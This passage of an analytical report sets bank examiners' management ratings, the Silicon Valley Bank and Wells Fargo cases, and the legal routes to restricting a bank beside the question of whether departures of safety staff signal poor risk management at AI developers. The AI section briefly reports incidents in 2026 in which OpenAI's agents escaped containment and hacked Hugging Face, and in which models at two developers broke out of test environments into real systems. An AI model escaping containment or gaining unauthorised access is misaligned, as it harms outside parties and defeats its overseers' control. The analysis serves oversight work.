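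Correia and colleagues used this difference to test the effects of strictness. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examinations, so chance largely determined which banks had the stricter federal examiners early in the 2008 crisis. Those banks had composite ratings about a quarter of a grade worse through the crisis and were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4 percent of banks failed.

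Supervisors closed the failing banks in the strict group about a year sooner. The average failure cost the deposit insurance fund 23 percent of the bank's assets, and failures in the strict group cost about 9 percentage points less. A judgment can therefore reduce the damage even when it comes too late to save the bank. But the stricter supervision also reduced lending, including types with relatively low default rates. Tomy pointed out that the experiment shows the effects of stricter supervision, not whether supervision is effective in general.

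The differences between individual examiners are larger than the average gap between agencies. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. They predicted each composite rating from the bank's accounts, its state and the date, and called the difference between the actual and predicted rating "discretion". Their sample covers only banks that rotate among examiners, which excludes the largest ones. Rotation should give examiners in the same state banks of similar quality, so an examiner's consistent harshness probably reflects the examiner rather than the banks.

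In simulations, a bank that would otherwise be rated 2 had a 4.2 percent chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse because of who the examiner was, and a 5 percent chance of getting a 1 for the same reason. By comparison, 6.7 percent of banks rated 2 moved to a 3 at their next examination. A change of examiner could therefore account for many of the downgrades that seem to reflect a decline in the bank.

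Being rated one grade more harshly for reasons unrelated to its condition caused a bank to raise its capital ratio by about a quarter of the typical level within a year and sharply reduce its loan growth. Banks in states with less predictable examiners also held more capital and lent more cautiously beforehand, perhaps to protect themselves against a harsh examiner.

But when examiners used their discretion to grade a bank more harshly than its accounts implied, more of its loans tended to go bad in the following quarter. The researchers designed this test to cover mainly loans made before the examination, because a bank can respond to a harsh rating by changing its new lending but can do little about existing loans. Actual ratings also predicted changes in loan performance better than ratings calculated from the accounts alone. This is good evidence that examiners' judgment is useful, although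 the examiners who departed furthest from the calculated ratings predicted no better than their colleagues.

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in the Federal Reserve's composite ratings of bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. These ratings put more explicit emphasis on risk management than CAMELS does. The study covered 25,245 examinations of 2,593 companies from 2005 to 2023. A model using earlier ratings, accounts and market data explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in the ratings. The researchers call the remaining 20 to 30 percent the "examiner-specific effect".

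The name overstates the method's precision. Tomy objected that what the model doesn't explain includes the examiner's insight and judgment, but also random noise, measurement error and any public information the model left out. The researchers use this leftover as a measurement in further calculations, which can bias the results and make them look more certain than they are. Tomy recommended putting the public information and the signs of private information into a single model.

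The part that the model doesn't explain could also understate how much examiners contribute. The model includes earlier ratings, which reflect what previous examiners learned in private, so some of the 70 to 80 percent it explains is old examiner judgment.

Beyhaghi and colleagues offer some evidence that the variation in ratings their model leaves unexplained is not all noise. Ratings differed more from the model's predictions when examiners visited in person, particularly at privately held companies, about which the public knows least. They differed less when the examiners' office was more than 50 miles away. Random error would not obviously produce this pattern, but the effects are tiny, at about 0.03 of a grade each. They support the idea that examiners learn private information on site, but they don't show that this information explains most of the remaining variation.

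Examiners' strictness also changes over time. Relative to the model, they were most lenient during the financial crisis and strictest in 2014, after Congress tightened the rules. They became more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. An overseer who compared a rating from 2014 with one from 2022 could mistake a change in examiners' strictness for a change in the bank.

### Evidence on the management rating itself

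The tests of failure, staleness and the examiner's identity described so far all use composite ratings. Cole and Gunther used component ratings only to order banks with the same composite. Some of the tests' results may carry over to the management rating, because it strongly influences the composite. But a composite can predict failure well because of its capital and asset quality grades, even if the management grade adds little.

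The most direct evidence comes from a working paper by Gaul and Jones (2021), published by the OCC. They examined ratings from 1984 to 2020 and found that both the composite rating and the management component were statistically significant predictors of banks' later performance and of risk measures that matter to supervisors. However, a statistically significant relationship can still be too weak to guide decisions about a single bank.

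Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight examiners give each of the six components in the composite rating. Management had about 49 percent of the weight, asset quality 15 percent, capital 12 percent and earnings 11 percent. The other two components had little. Management's share rose to 56 percent after the financial crisis.

They also found that a bank's accounts explain its management grade less well than its grades for asset quality and earnings. Examiners may be learning things that the accounts don't show, or they may disagree about what good management looks like. The researchers lean toward disagreement, which would make ratings inconsistent, and cite psychological research in which people trusted face-to-face impressions too much.

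To test whether the composite rating gives management too much weight, researchers recalculated it with a fixed formula that weighted management at 29 percent. The recalculated rating was slightly better than the actual one at predicting which banks' existing loans would deteriorate in the next quarter, but worse at predicting the next examiner's rating. The second test favours the actual rating, because that rating may have influenced the next examiner.

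The result offers some support for giving management less weight, as FFIEC proposed in 2026, but none for making examiners wait until weak management has caused material financial risk. A test that looks one quarter ahead at loan payments would also miss much of what the management grade is meant to cover, such as a weak audit department or a dominant chief executive, which might take years to do harm.

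It is still unclear whether the management grade worsens earlier than the others. In the banks that Correia and colleagues followed, every component worsened before failure, but downgrades were most common for capital, asset quality and earnings. That pattern fits a sample in which most banks failed because of bad loans, and it does not suggest that management stood out as an early warning. Tomy asked which components predict failure best, but Correia and colleagues did not test them separately.

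Individual cases can't settle the question either. Agarwal and colleagues use Silicon Valley Bank as an example of useful discretion, because examiners gave it a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else, and the management rating worsened the composite to 3. Correia and colleagues list the bank's composite as 2 and treat that rating as a rare miss. The two papers may be using ratings from different dates.

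### How many warnings are false alarms

Even an accurate warning sign produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. A flagged bank's chance of failing equals the share of failing banks that had the flag, multiplied by the overall failure rate and divided by the share of all banks that had the flag.

Based on figures from Correia and colleagues, about 29 in every 10,000 banks failed within a year. About 27 of those 29 had a composite rating of 3 or worse before failing. But about 1,000 of the 10,000 banks had such a rating, and some 973 of them did not fail within the year. A stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more failures.

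| Composite rating that counts as a warning | Failing banks flagged in the year before | All banks flagged | Chance that a flagged bank fails within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or worse | 93% | 10% | about 3% |
| 4 or 5 | 87% | 3% | about 8% |
| 5 | 70% | 1% | about 20% |

The last column is approximate because the published shares are rounded. It also averages calm years together with crisis years, when a bad rating was a much more serious sign.

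None of these studies reports the rates needed to repeat the calculation for the management rating, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 1 percent of banks fail within two years, and that 60 percent of the banks that fail and 8 percent of those that survive had a poor management rating, meaning 3 or worse. Among 10,000 banks, 100 fail, and 60 of them had a poor rating. Of the 9,900 that survive, 792 also had one. So 60 of the 852 banks with a poor rating fail, or about 7 percent. That is seven times the average rate, but about 93 percent of the banks with a poor rating survive.

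The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If examiners gave a poor management rating to 4 percent of the surviving banks instead of 8, the chance would rise to about 13 percent. If only half a percent of banks failed, with the original flag rates, it would drop to under 4 percent. An overseer of AI developers could not estimate comparable rates, because there are too few such companies.

Counting every flagged bank that survives as a false alarm is too broad. Some survive because the rating made them raise capital or replace managers, and others lose a lot of money without failing. Cole and Gunther noted that supervisors designed the ratings to summarise a bank's condition, not to measure its chance of failing. By the official definition, a bank rated 3 is unlikely to fail.

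An overseer can accept more false alarms when the warning triggers a milder response. A 7 percent chance of failure could easily justify sending examiners back six months early, which would take a few weeks of their time and cause some disruption at the bank. It would be a much weaker reason to block a merger or remove a chief executive, because the supervisor would penalize about 13 banks that were going to survive for every one that was going to fail.

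## What supervisors did with poor management findings at two banks

Identifying poor management at a bank protects people only if the supervisor then makes the bank change. Examiners had been recording weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank's risk management since 2018, but they had never restricted the bank when it failed in March 2023. By contrast, the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks, from growing for more than seven years because of how it was run.

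### Silicon Valley Bank's ratings and findings

Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, wrote in the cover letter that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". The review includes the bank's normally confidential ratings, so outsiders can see what examiners knew and when.

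| Date | Event | Management rating |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Examiners write that the bank still needs "significant efforts" to bring risk management up to standard | 2 |
| April 2020 | They describe its risk function as immature and short of authority, tools and resources | 2 |
| May 2021 | They call management "reactive as opposed to proactive" in identifying some risks | 2 |
| November 2021 | A new, larger team issues six findings on liquidity and considers a failing grade for governance, but postpones it | 2 |
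| April 2022 | The chief risk officer leaves | 2 |
| 31 May 2022 | The team issues three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit | 2 |
| 17 August 2022 | The team lowers the management and composite ratings to 3, and gives the parent company a "deficient-1" for governance and controls | 3 |
| December 2022 | The bank fills the chief risk officer's post | 3 |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails, with an enforcement action still in draft | 3 |

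The reviewers concluded that examiners could have justified a management rating of 3 in May 2021. The examiners kept the rating at 2 because the bank was performing well and its weak controls had not yet led to losses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review. The reviewers called this "a backward-looking perspective". Under the threshold that FFIEC proposed in 2026, examiners would often have to reason similarly.

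The chief risk officer's departure was partly an attempt to fix a problem, because supervisors and the bank had both concluded that the officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. The post then stayed empty for about eight months while interest rates rose, and a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the department. Federal rules required a bank of that size to have a chief risk officer, but supervisors decided not to cite a violation because the bank was actively looking for a replacement.

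The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. The oldest dated from June 2019.

A grade of deficient-1 creates a presumption that supervisors will take at least informal enforcement action. The Federal Reserve and California's bank regulator therefore planned a memorandum of understanding with the bank. Federal Reserve officials told GAO they started this action in July 2022. GAO's preliminary report, quoted in RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023), had given the start as August. When the bank failed, the draft memorandum was on its way to the California regulator for another review.

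### Why the findings did not lead to force

Supervisors had good evidence of poor governance by late 2021, but took another nine months to change the rating. The new team considered a deficient-1 rating that November. The team and staff of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington decided that they lacked enough support for it, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. Board staff granted a waiver to postpone the ratings, and the team used the time to examine governance fully. The examination produced stronger evidence, but the bank meanwhile kept a satisfactory rating that its supervisors doubted.

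Staff repeatedly told the reviewers that expectations had changed after 2018. They felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one, although no formal policy required this. In 2021, for example, they told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Barr had some stake in this explanation, since the change happened under his predecessor. The reviewers thought the change had played a role but admitted its effect was hard to judge.

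The Federal Reserve's structure probably added to the delay. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to set the bank's ratings, but it sought agreement from Board staff, who also graded its work as a supervisor and rated its supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022, the year before the failure. Enforcement also involved lawyers and the state regulator, and some participants wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything to the memorandum. GAO found a similar delay at another large institution, where the Federal Reserve took about ten months to issue an informal enforcement action after a June 2022 downgrade.

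GAO partly blames vague procedures. Federal Reserve examiners consider ten factors when deciding whether to escalate, including the number of open findings, but the guidance doesn't specify how many are too many. Yet Silicon Valley Bank's examiners generally told GAO that the procedures were clear and easy to apply, though a few wanted more detail. The examiners may have understood the procedures and delayed because nothing in them required a decision.

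GAO also suggests that the Federal Reserve was slow because it had no enforceable standards specific to corporate governance and risk management. Since 2021, a Federal Reserve regulation has barred enforcement actions based only on a bank's failure to follow supervisory guidance. But additional rules might not have helped much, because supervisors were reluctant to use the existing ones and overlooked apparent breaches of them. The bank had gone without a risk officer, and its own stress test showed that it had less in readily available funds than a federal rule required. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the 30-day gap as "operational" and did not order an immediate correction.

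The reviewers thought the three findings from May 2022 were serious enough to justify immediate enforcement action. Supervisors could have limited the bank's risk-taking while it repaired its controls, required more reports to its board, or made it hire an independent reviewer.

### Whether the danger was already visible in the accounts

A witness at a House hearing in May 2023 drew a different lesson. The witness compared supervision to management consulting and argued that examiners should direct their attention and existing powers to the core balance-sheet risks that sank the bank (House Oversight Committee, 2023).

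The open findings give this argument some support. Thirteen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or information security. Six concerned liquidity, and only one, from November 2022, concerned interest-rate risk. Yet the bank had breached its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noticed deficiencies from 2020 but at first raised them only as advice. They discussed lowering the market-risk rating in January 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, but the bank failed before they finished.

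Supervisors also misjudged the bank's liquidity. In a letter of 17 August 2022, they described its buffer as sufficient, but by the end of that month the bank's stress test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days.

Outsiders could see Silicon Valley Bank's rapid growth, its reliance on uninsured deposits and the falling value of its bonds. Supervisors also had access to its internal limit breaches and stress tests. The witness was therefore right that supervisors gave too little weight to financial evidence. They also failed to recognise some of the most dangerous risks until late, so the common account that they knew the problem and failed to act is incomplete.

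The bank's risk figures depended on assumptions that management could change. In April 2022, management responded to a breach of the interest-rate limit by assuming that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. The model then showed less risk, although the bank had not changed its balance sheet. That October, management also changed two assumptions in the liquidity stress test. One change reduced the measured need for funds by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. An examiner who asked why management had made these changes would have had reason to worry, even though the revised figures might have looked reassuring.

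The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that supervisors of large banks assess both forward-looking risks and financial indicators. That seems right, because examiners lowered the bank's management rating almost seven months before it failed, but only after it had bought its bonds and depositors had begun to withdraw money.

It is also unclear whether an earlier memorandum would have saved the bank. The draft listed board and executive oversight, and the programmes for risk, technology, liquidity, outside suppliers and audit, but did not name interest-rate risk. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. The reviewers thought better preparation for emergency borrowing would probably not have prevented the failure, but could have made it more orderly.

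### The asset cap on Wells Fargo

In September 2016, regulators fined Wells Fargo because employees trying to meet sales targets had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. Other abuses came to light the following year. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the company from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, a little under $2 trillion, until it improved its governance and controls. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls the punishment unprecedented.

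The Federal Reserve based the order on consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns, not on a shortage of capital. It also announced that the bank would replace four directors by the end of the year (the announcement is cited in a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats). To get the cap removed, the company had to make its board more effective and improve its company-wide compliance and operational risk programmes, according to Wells Fargo (2025). It also had to pay for an independent review of the work.

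A bank under such a cap can still make new loans, but it has to sell or run down other assets to make room. The lost growth gives shareholders a reason to press for the problems to be fixed, and the cap keeps a badly controlled bank from getting bigger in the meantime. The supervisor can impose the cap without estimating how much harm the bad management will do.

The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap on 3 June 2025, after reviewing the bank's repairs and the independent assessment. In a statement quoted in RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), Barr attributed the success to focused executives, strong board oversight and strict supervision. He did not try to separate the cap's effect from other factors, which would be difficult with only one capped bank.

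The cap was probably expensive for the bank. Its shares surged when the Federal Reserve lifted the cap, which suggests investors expected higher profits without it. The cap also became tighter in real terms each year, because it was a fixed dollar amount and consumer prices rose by more than a quarter over the period. It could also have hurt customers. In April 2020, the Federal Reserve temporarily loosened it so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

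Evidence on the bank's conduct is mixed. The House Democrats list penalties that followed the order, including a $385 million insurance settlement in 2019 and a $35 million fine from the securities regulator. But a penalty imposed after the order can be for conduct before it, as the insurance settlement was, so the list doesn't show that the cap failed.

The order shows that a supervisor can restrict a bank because of its governance even when its capital is adequate. It is weaker evidence that supervisors will act on early warnings, since this one acted about 17 months after the scandal became public, when customers had already been harmed. To be effective, a similar cap on Silicon Valley Bank would have had to come during its rapid growth from 2019 to 2021, when examiners still rated its management 2. By August 2022 its deposits were shrinking, so a limit on growth would have achieved little.

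### Legal routes from a management judgment to a restriction

The Federal Reserve restricted Wells Fargo through a cease-and-desist order. Supervisors can issue one when a bank breaks the law or engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice", which roughly means conduct imprudent enough to endanger the bank. Congress has also given supervisors more specific powers, which they can use when a bank receives a poor rating or breaches managerial standards.

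Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(b)(8), a supervisor may deem a bank to be engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice if the bank received a less than satisfactory rating for management, asset quality, earnings or liquidity in its latest examination report and has not corrected the deficiency. After giving the bank notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the supervisor may apply prompt corrective action under 12 U.S.C. 1831o(g) as if the bank's capital were one category lower.

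| Category by capital | Treatment after a poor rating | What the bank may face |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | As adequately capitalised | Needs FDIC permission to accept brokered deposits, which it obtains through intermediaries |
| Adequately capitalised | As undercapitalised | A capital restoration plan, limits on asset growth, and a need for approval to expand |
| Undercapitalised | As significantly undercapitalised | Orders to raise capital, restrict its activities, or replace directors and executives |

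Silicon Valley Bank became a candidate for this treatment in August 2022, when its management rating fell to 3. Because the bank was well capitalised, the main consequence would have been a restriction on brokered deposits, as limits on growth start one category further down. Reclassification therefore has the least effect on a bank with poor management and plenty of capital, where a management rating should give the most warning.

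This route also depends on examiners giving the poor rating. If FFIEC's 2026 threshold made management grades of 3 rarer, supervisors could reclassify fewer banks on that basis. A poor market-risk rating would not qualify instead, because Congress listed the qualifying ratings before FFIEC added that component.

The managerial standards in 12 U.S.C. 1831p-1, also known as section 39, can have more force. They cover matters such as internal controls, audit, interest-rate exposure, asset growth and pay. If a bank fails to meet them, its supervisor can require a plan to correct the problem. If the bank doesn't submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, the supervisor must order it to correct the deficiency and may also freeze its growth, even if it is well capitalised. The supervisor must impose some restriction if the bank has recently undergone what the supervisor defines as extraordinary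 growth.

Two of the three supervisors have hardly used section 39 to escalate concerns. The FDIC has used it three times since January 2018, and Federal Reserve officials told GAO in 2024 that they had not used it at all. The Federal Reserve officials considered it less effective because it excludes banks' parent companies. That explanation is weak for Silicon Valley Bank, which held almost all of its group's assets.

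The OCC went further in 2014, when it adopted enforceable standards under section 39 for risk governance and board oversight at banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Its examiners told GAO that the standards helped because examiners could base escalation on regulation instead of guidance.

GAO also describes how the OCC escalated concerns at a small bank with a growing financial technology business. Examiners first criticised the bank's risk assessments and credit controls. About three months later they examined the technology business, found two violations, took informal enforcement action and required a safety and soundness plan. The bank did not comply with the plan and kept expanding the business aggressively, so the OCC took formal enforcement action. GAO considers the OCC's response timely and appropriate, though the bank might have avoided serious trouble without it.

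Another way to reduce delay is to make escalation the default. In August 2023, the FDIC told examiners to consider an enforcement action whenever a serious finding remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to pursue one. Signature Bank's liquidity findings from 2018 were still open when it failed, and the FDIC took enforcement action only the day before. Under the 2023 instruction, examiners would have had to consider enforcement as early as 2019, though they could still have decided against it.

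In March 2024, GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve adopt clearer, measurable criteria. Federal Reserve officials objected that more specific criteria could limit examiners' discretion when new kinds of risk emerge, but the agency accepted the recommendation. In August 2026, its staff told GAO that they were still evaluating the procedures. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted on GAO's proposal for mandatory triggers based on signs other than capital.

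## Departures of safety staff

Supervisors knew why Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer left in April 2022 and could see that the position stayed vacant. Outsiders usually learn of a comparable departure from an AI developer through a leaked memo or the person's own social media post. News reports then describe quite different events in similar terms, so an overseer needs a strict definition of which events to count.

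### What counts as a departure

A safety departure can be defined as any case in which someone whose main job was to find, measure or limit the dangers of a company's models stops doing that job there. This includes dismissals and transfers to unrelated work. It excludes people who left other jobs over safety concerns, although their reasons may still deserve attention. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached more than 100 million people, is excluded because his job was to train models.

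Several departures are better evidence than one only if they could share a cause, which generally means they happened at the same company within a few months. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers had quit OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week. They included Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, and Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI who objected to advertisements in ChatGPT. Sharma and Hitzig had different employers and different complaints, so their departures were linked mainly by news coverage.

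Hitzig gave a reason that an overseer could check. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, and she expected it to abandon those promises under commercial pressure, according to Tech Brew (2026). Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had often seen how hard it was to act on one's values, but he didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. A resignation without a stated reason is weak evidence of bad management, but it isn't evidence of good management either, because the person leaving may want another job in the industry or may have signed an exit agreement that restricts speech.

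Closing a safety team is different from losing its members. A company can close a team and keep everyone in it, which preserves their knowledge but removes a unit with its own leader and agenda. A team can also formally continue after most of its experienced people leave. The effect of a departure also depends on the person's authority. Losing a researcher may slow a project, but losing someone who could delay a release removes a check on the company's executives, at least until a successor has the same authority.

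### OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI probably has the longest public record of safety staff departures. Its Superalignment team worked on ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever made no such complaint and founded a new AI company the following month. After the resignations, OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

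Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, estimated that of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, about 16 remained. These departures form a cluster, but not everyone on the list left in protest. Schulman said he was joining Anthropic to focus on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research.

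Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, and the company disbanded that team too. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, left soon afterwards. She cited a change in the company's culture since important colleagues had gone, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that Steven Adler had also left. He warned that AI labs in general were taking a risky gamble.

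In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI after two years as head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The company named an interim head and began looking for a permanent one. Heidecke's work included evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which gave him some influence over releases, though this does not amount to a veto. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described his exit as part of a larger leadership shake-up, so safety may not have been the main cause.

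Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that also investigated the incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes both sides' statements. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

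When an employer dismisses someone, that person's motives matter much less than whether the employer's stated reason is true. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders can't check the reason it gave.

David Robinson resigned soon afterwards. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote in the Atlantic that the company was rushing between launches and "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his description of a safety approach that starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and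 that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic has had fewer public departures over safety. Coxon's was one of the first, according to *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Reporter.gr's Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly".

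His complaint was narrower than that line suggests. Coxon told Mills (2026, *Scoop*) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He thought the company's safety efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human abilities without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

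Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). But Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied on his own account that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". An overseer could learn more from that reply than from the resignation, because Hubinger works on the problem and was describing the state of his employer's research. The reply would still not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, since they probably have no such plan either.

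Google's best-known departure is even weaker evidence of bad management. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left in May 2023. He said that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He was not safety staff under the strict definition. Mills mentions other researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work. Entrepreneur includes xAI in its account of the early 2026 exits, but it doesn't separate executives from researchers, or ethical objections from worries about speed. An executive who leaves because he thinks xAI moves too fast may be right, but his exit doesn't reduce the number of people checking its models.

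### From a departure to a judgment about the company

The inference from "safety staff left" to "the company manages risk badly" needs four premises:

1. The person left because of how the company handles risk.
2. The person was in a position to see how it handles risk.
3. The person's judgment was correct.
4. The problem continued after the departure.

Robinson's case does well on the first two. He gave his reason publicly, and as someone who oversaw a dozen safety reports, he would have seen how much time each launch allowed for them. The third is in dispute. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, but a company could fall well short of that standard and still be more careful than all its competitors. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet assess the fourth.

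Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any of them vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He had worked there for four months, training models, and reported no safety failure at the company. His resignation supports a claim about how competition affects AI developers, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic is managed worse than other developers.

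Uncertainty accumulates across the four premises. If an overseer thought each one 80 percent likely, given that the earlier ones were true, the probability that all four were true would be about 41 percent (0.8^4). Even if one were false, the company might still be badly managed for reasons the leaver never saw. Several independent leavers describing the same failure would raise the probability, especially if they had worked on different projects.

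A departure can also do harm regardless of why the person left. If the only person who understood a dangerous-capability test leaves for a higher salary, the company has still lost the ability to run it well. The harm depends on whether the post matters, how long it stays empty and how good the successor is. Of the reasons to worry about departures, this one best fits Silicon Valley Bank's vacant risk post.

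The events of 2026 offer a rough check on whether departures of safety staff distinguish safer developers from less safe ones. By that summer, OpenAI had lost many safety staff, while Anthropic had few publicly known departures. Yet the two companies announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Someone ranking the two by resignations would not have predicted that both would have such an incident, though two companies are too few to settle the question and the incidents may have differed in scale.

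Timing also makes departures hard to use as warning signs. The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. Leike had resigned 26 months earlier, too early for his departure to count as a specific warning. News of Heidecke's exit came out the day before the attack began, which was too late to act on. Without a time limit set in advance, almost any resignation can look like a warning of some later incident.

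### Other reasons to leave

AI researchers have unusually good reasons to change jobs, and several of these reasons would cause a series of departures even at a well-run company. Each reason leaves somewhat different evidence.

| Explanation | What an overseer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Rapid hiring | More leavers, but a steady share of a growing team |
| Share sales | Exits soon after staff can sell, in every department |
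| Better offers | Leavers take similar jobs at competitors, and other technical teams lose people at the same rate |
| New ventures | Colleagues leave together, often from several teams |
| Disagreement over research direction | Exits mostly from projects that lost staff or computing power |
| Worsening risk management | Higher turnover in safety than elsewhere, and written objections before the exits |

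New ventures explain some of the departures from OpenAI. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, went on to co-found a start-up, as did Sutskever. Offers from competitors explain others. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, so the field kept their work on safety even though OpenAI lost it. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

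Money could soon have more influence on when employees leave. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, and employees who can sell their holdings can afford to resign. Mills presumes that employees with safety concerns who left earlier had waited until their shares vested. Such a delay wouldn't make their concerns false, but it means that a burst of exits after a stock market listing might reflect worries that had built up over years.

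Disagreement over research direction is the reason for leaving that is hardest to separate from bad risk management. Leike had argued with OpenAI's leaders for some time about priorities, and his team had not received the computing power the company promised it. How much a company spends on safety research is part of how it manages risk, even if an executive could describe the disagreement as an ordinary budget dispute. An overseer would have to judge whether the company's decision was reasonable, much as an examiner judges whether a bank spends enough on internal audit.

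### Why a count of leavers is not enough

Suppose six safety researchers leave a company in a year. Whether this is unusual depends on how many it employed and how many normally leave. The last column of the table below gives the chance that at least six people would leave through ordinary turnover, if each person decides independently. The team sizes and turnover rates are invented.

| Size of safety team | Normal yearly turnover | Expected leavers | Chance of six or more |
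|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 3 | 7% |
| 20 | 30% | 6 | 58% |
| 60 | 15% | 9 | 90% |
| 200 | 15% | 30 | over 99% |

Six exits are twice the normal number in the first row, which makes them worth asking about. In the last row, they are only a fifth of the normal number, so a journalist would be wrong to call them an exodus when the team is exceptionally stable.

Watching several companies makes a false alarm more likely. If five companies each had a safety team of 20 with 15 percent annual turnover, there would be about a 29 percent chance in any year that at least one team lost six or more people for ordinary reasons, and the press would naturally write about that team.

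The assumption of independence is also wrong, as Campbell's explanation suggests. People follow managers they trust, and a few exits can make those who remain less willing to stay. Clusters from innocent causes are therefore more common than the table implies. OpenAI's losses in 2024 are harder to dismiss. If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, about 14 of 30 people left within months, whereas normal turnover of 15 percent would mean four or five departures in a full year. Something beyond ordinary turnover was involved, but the cause can't be determined from the number alone.

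### What banks' risk officers can teach

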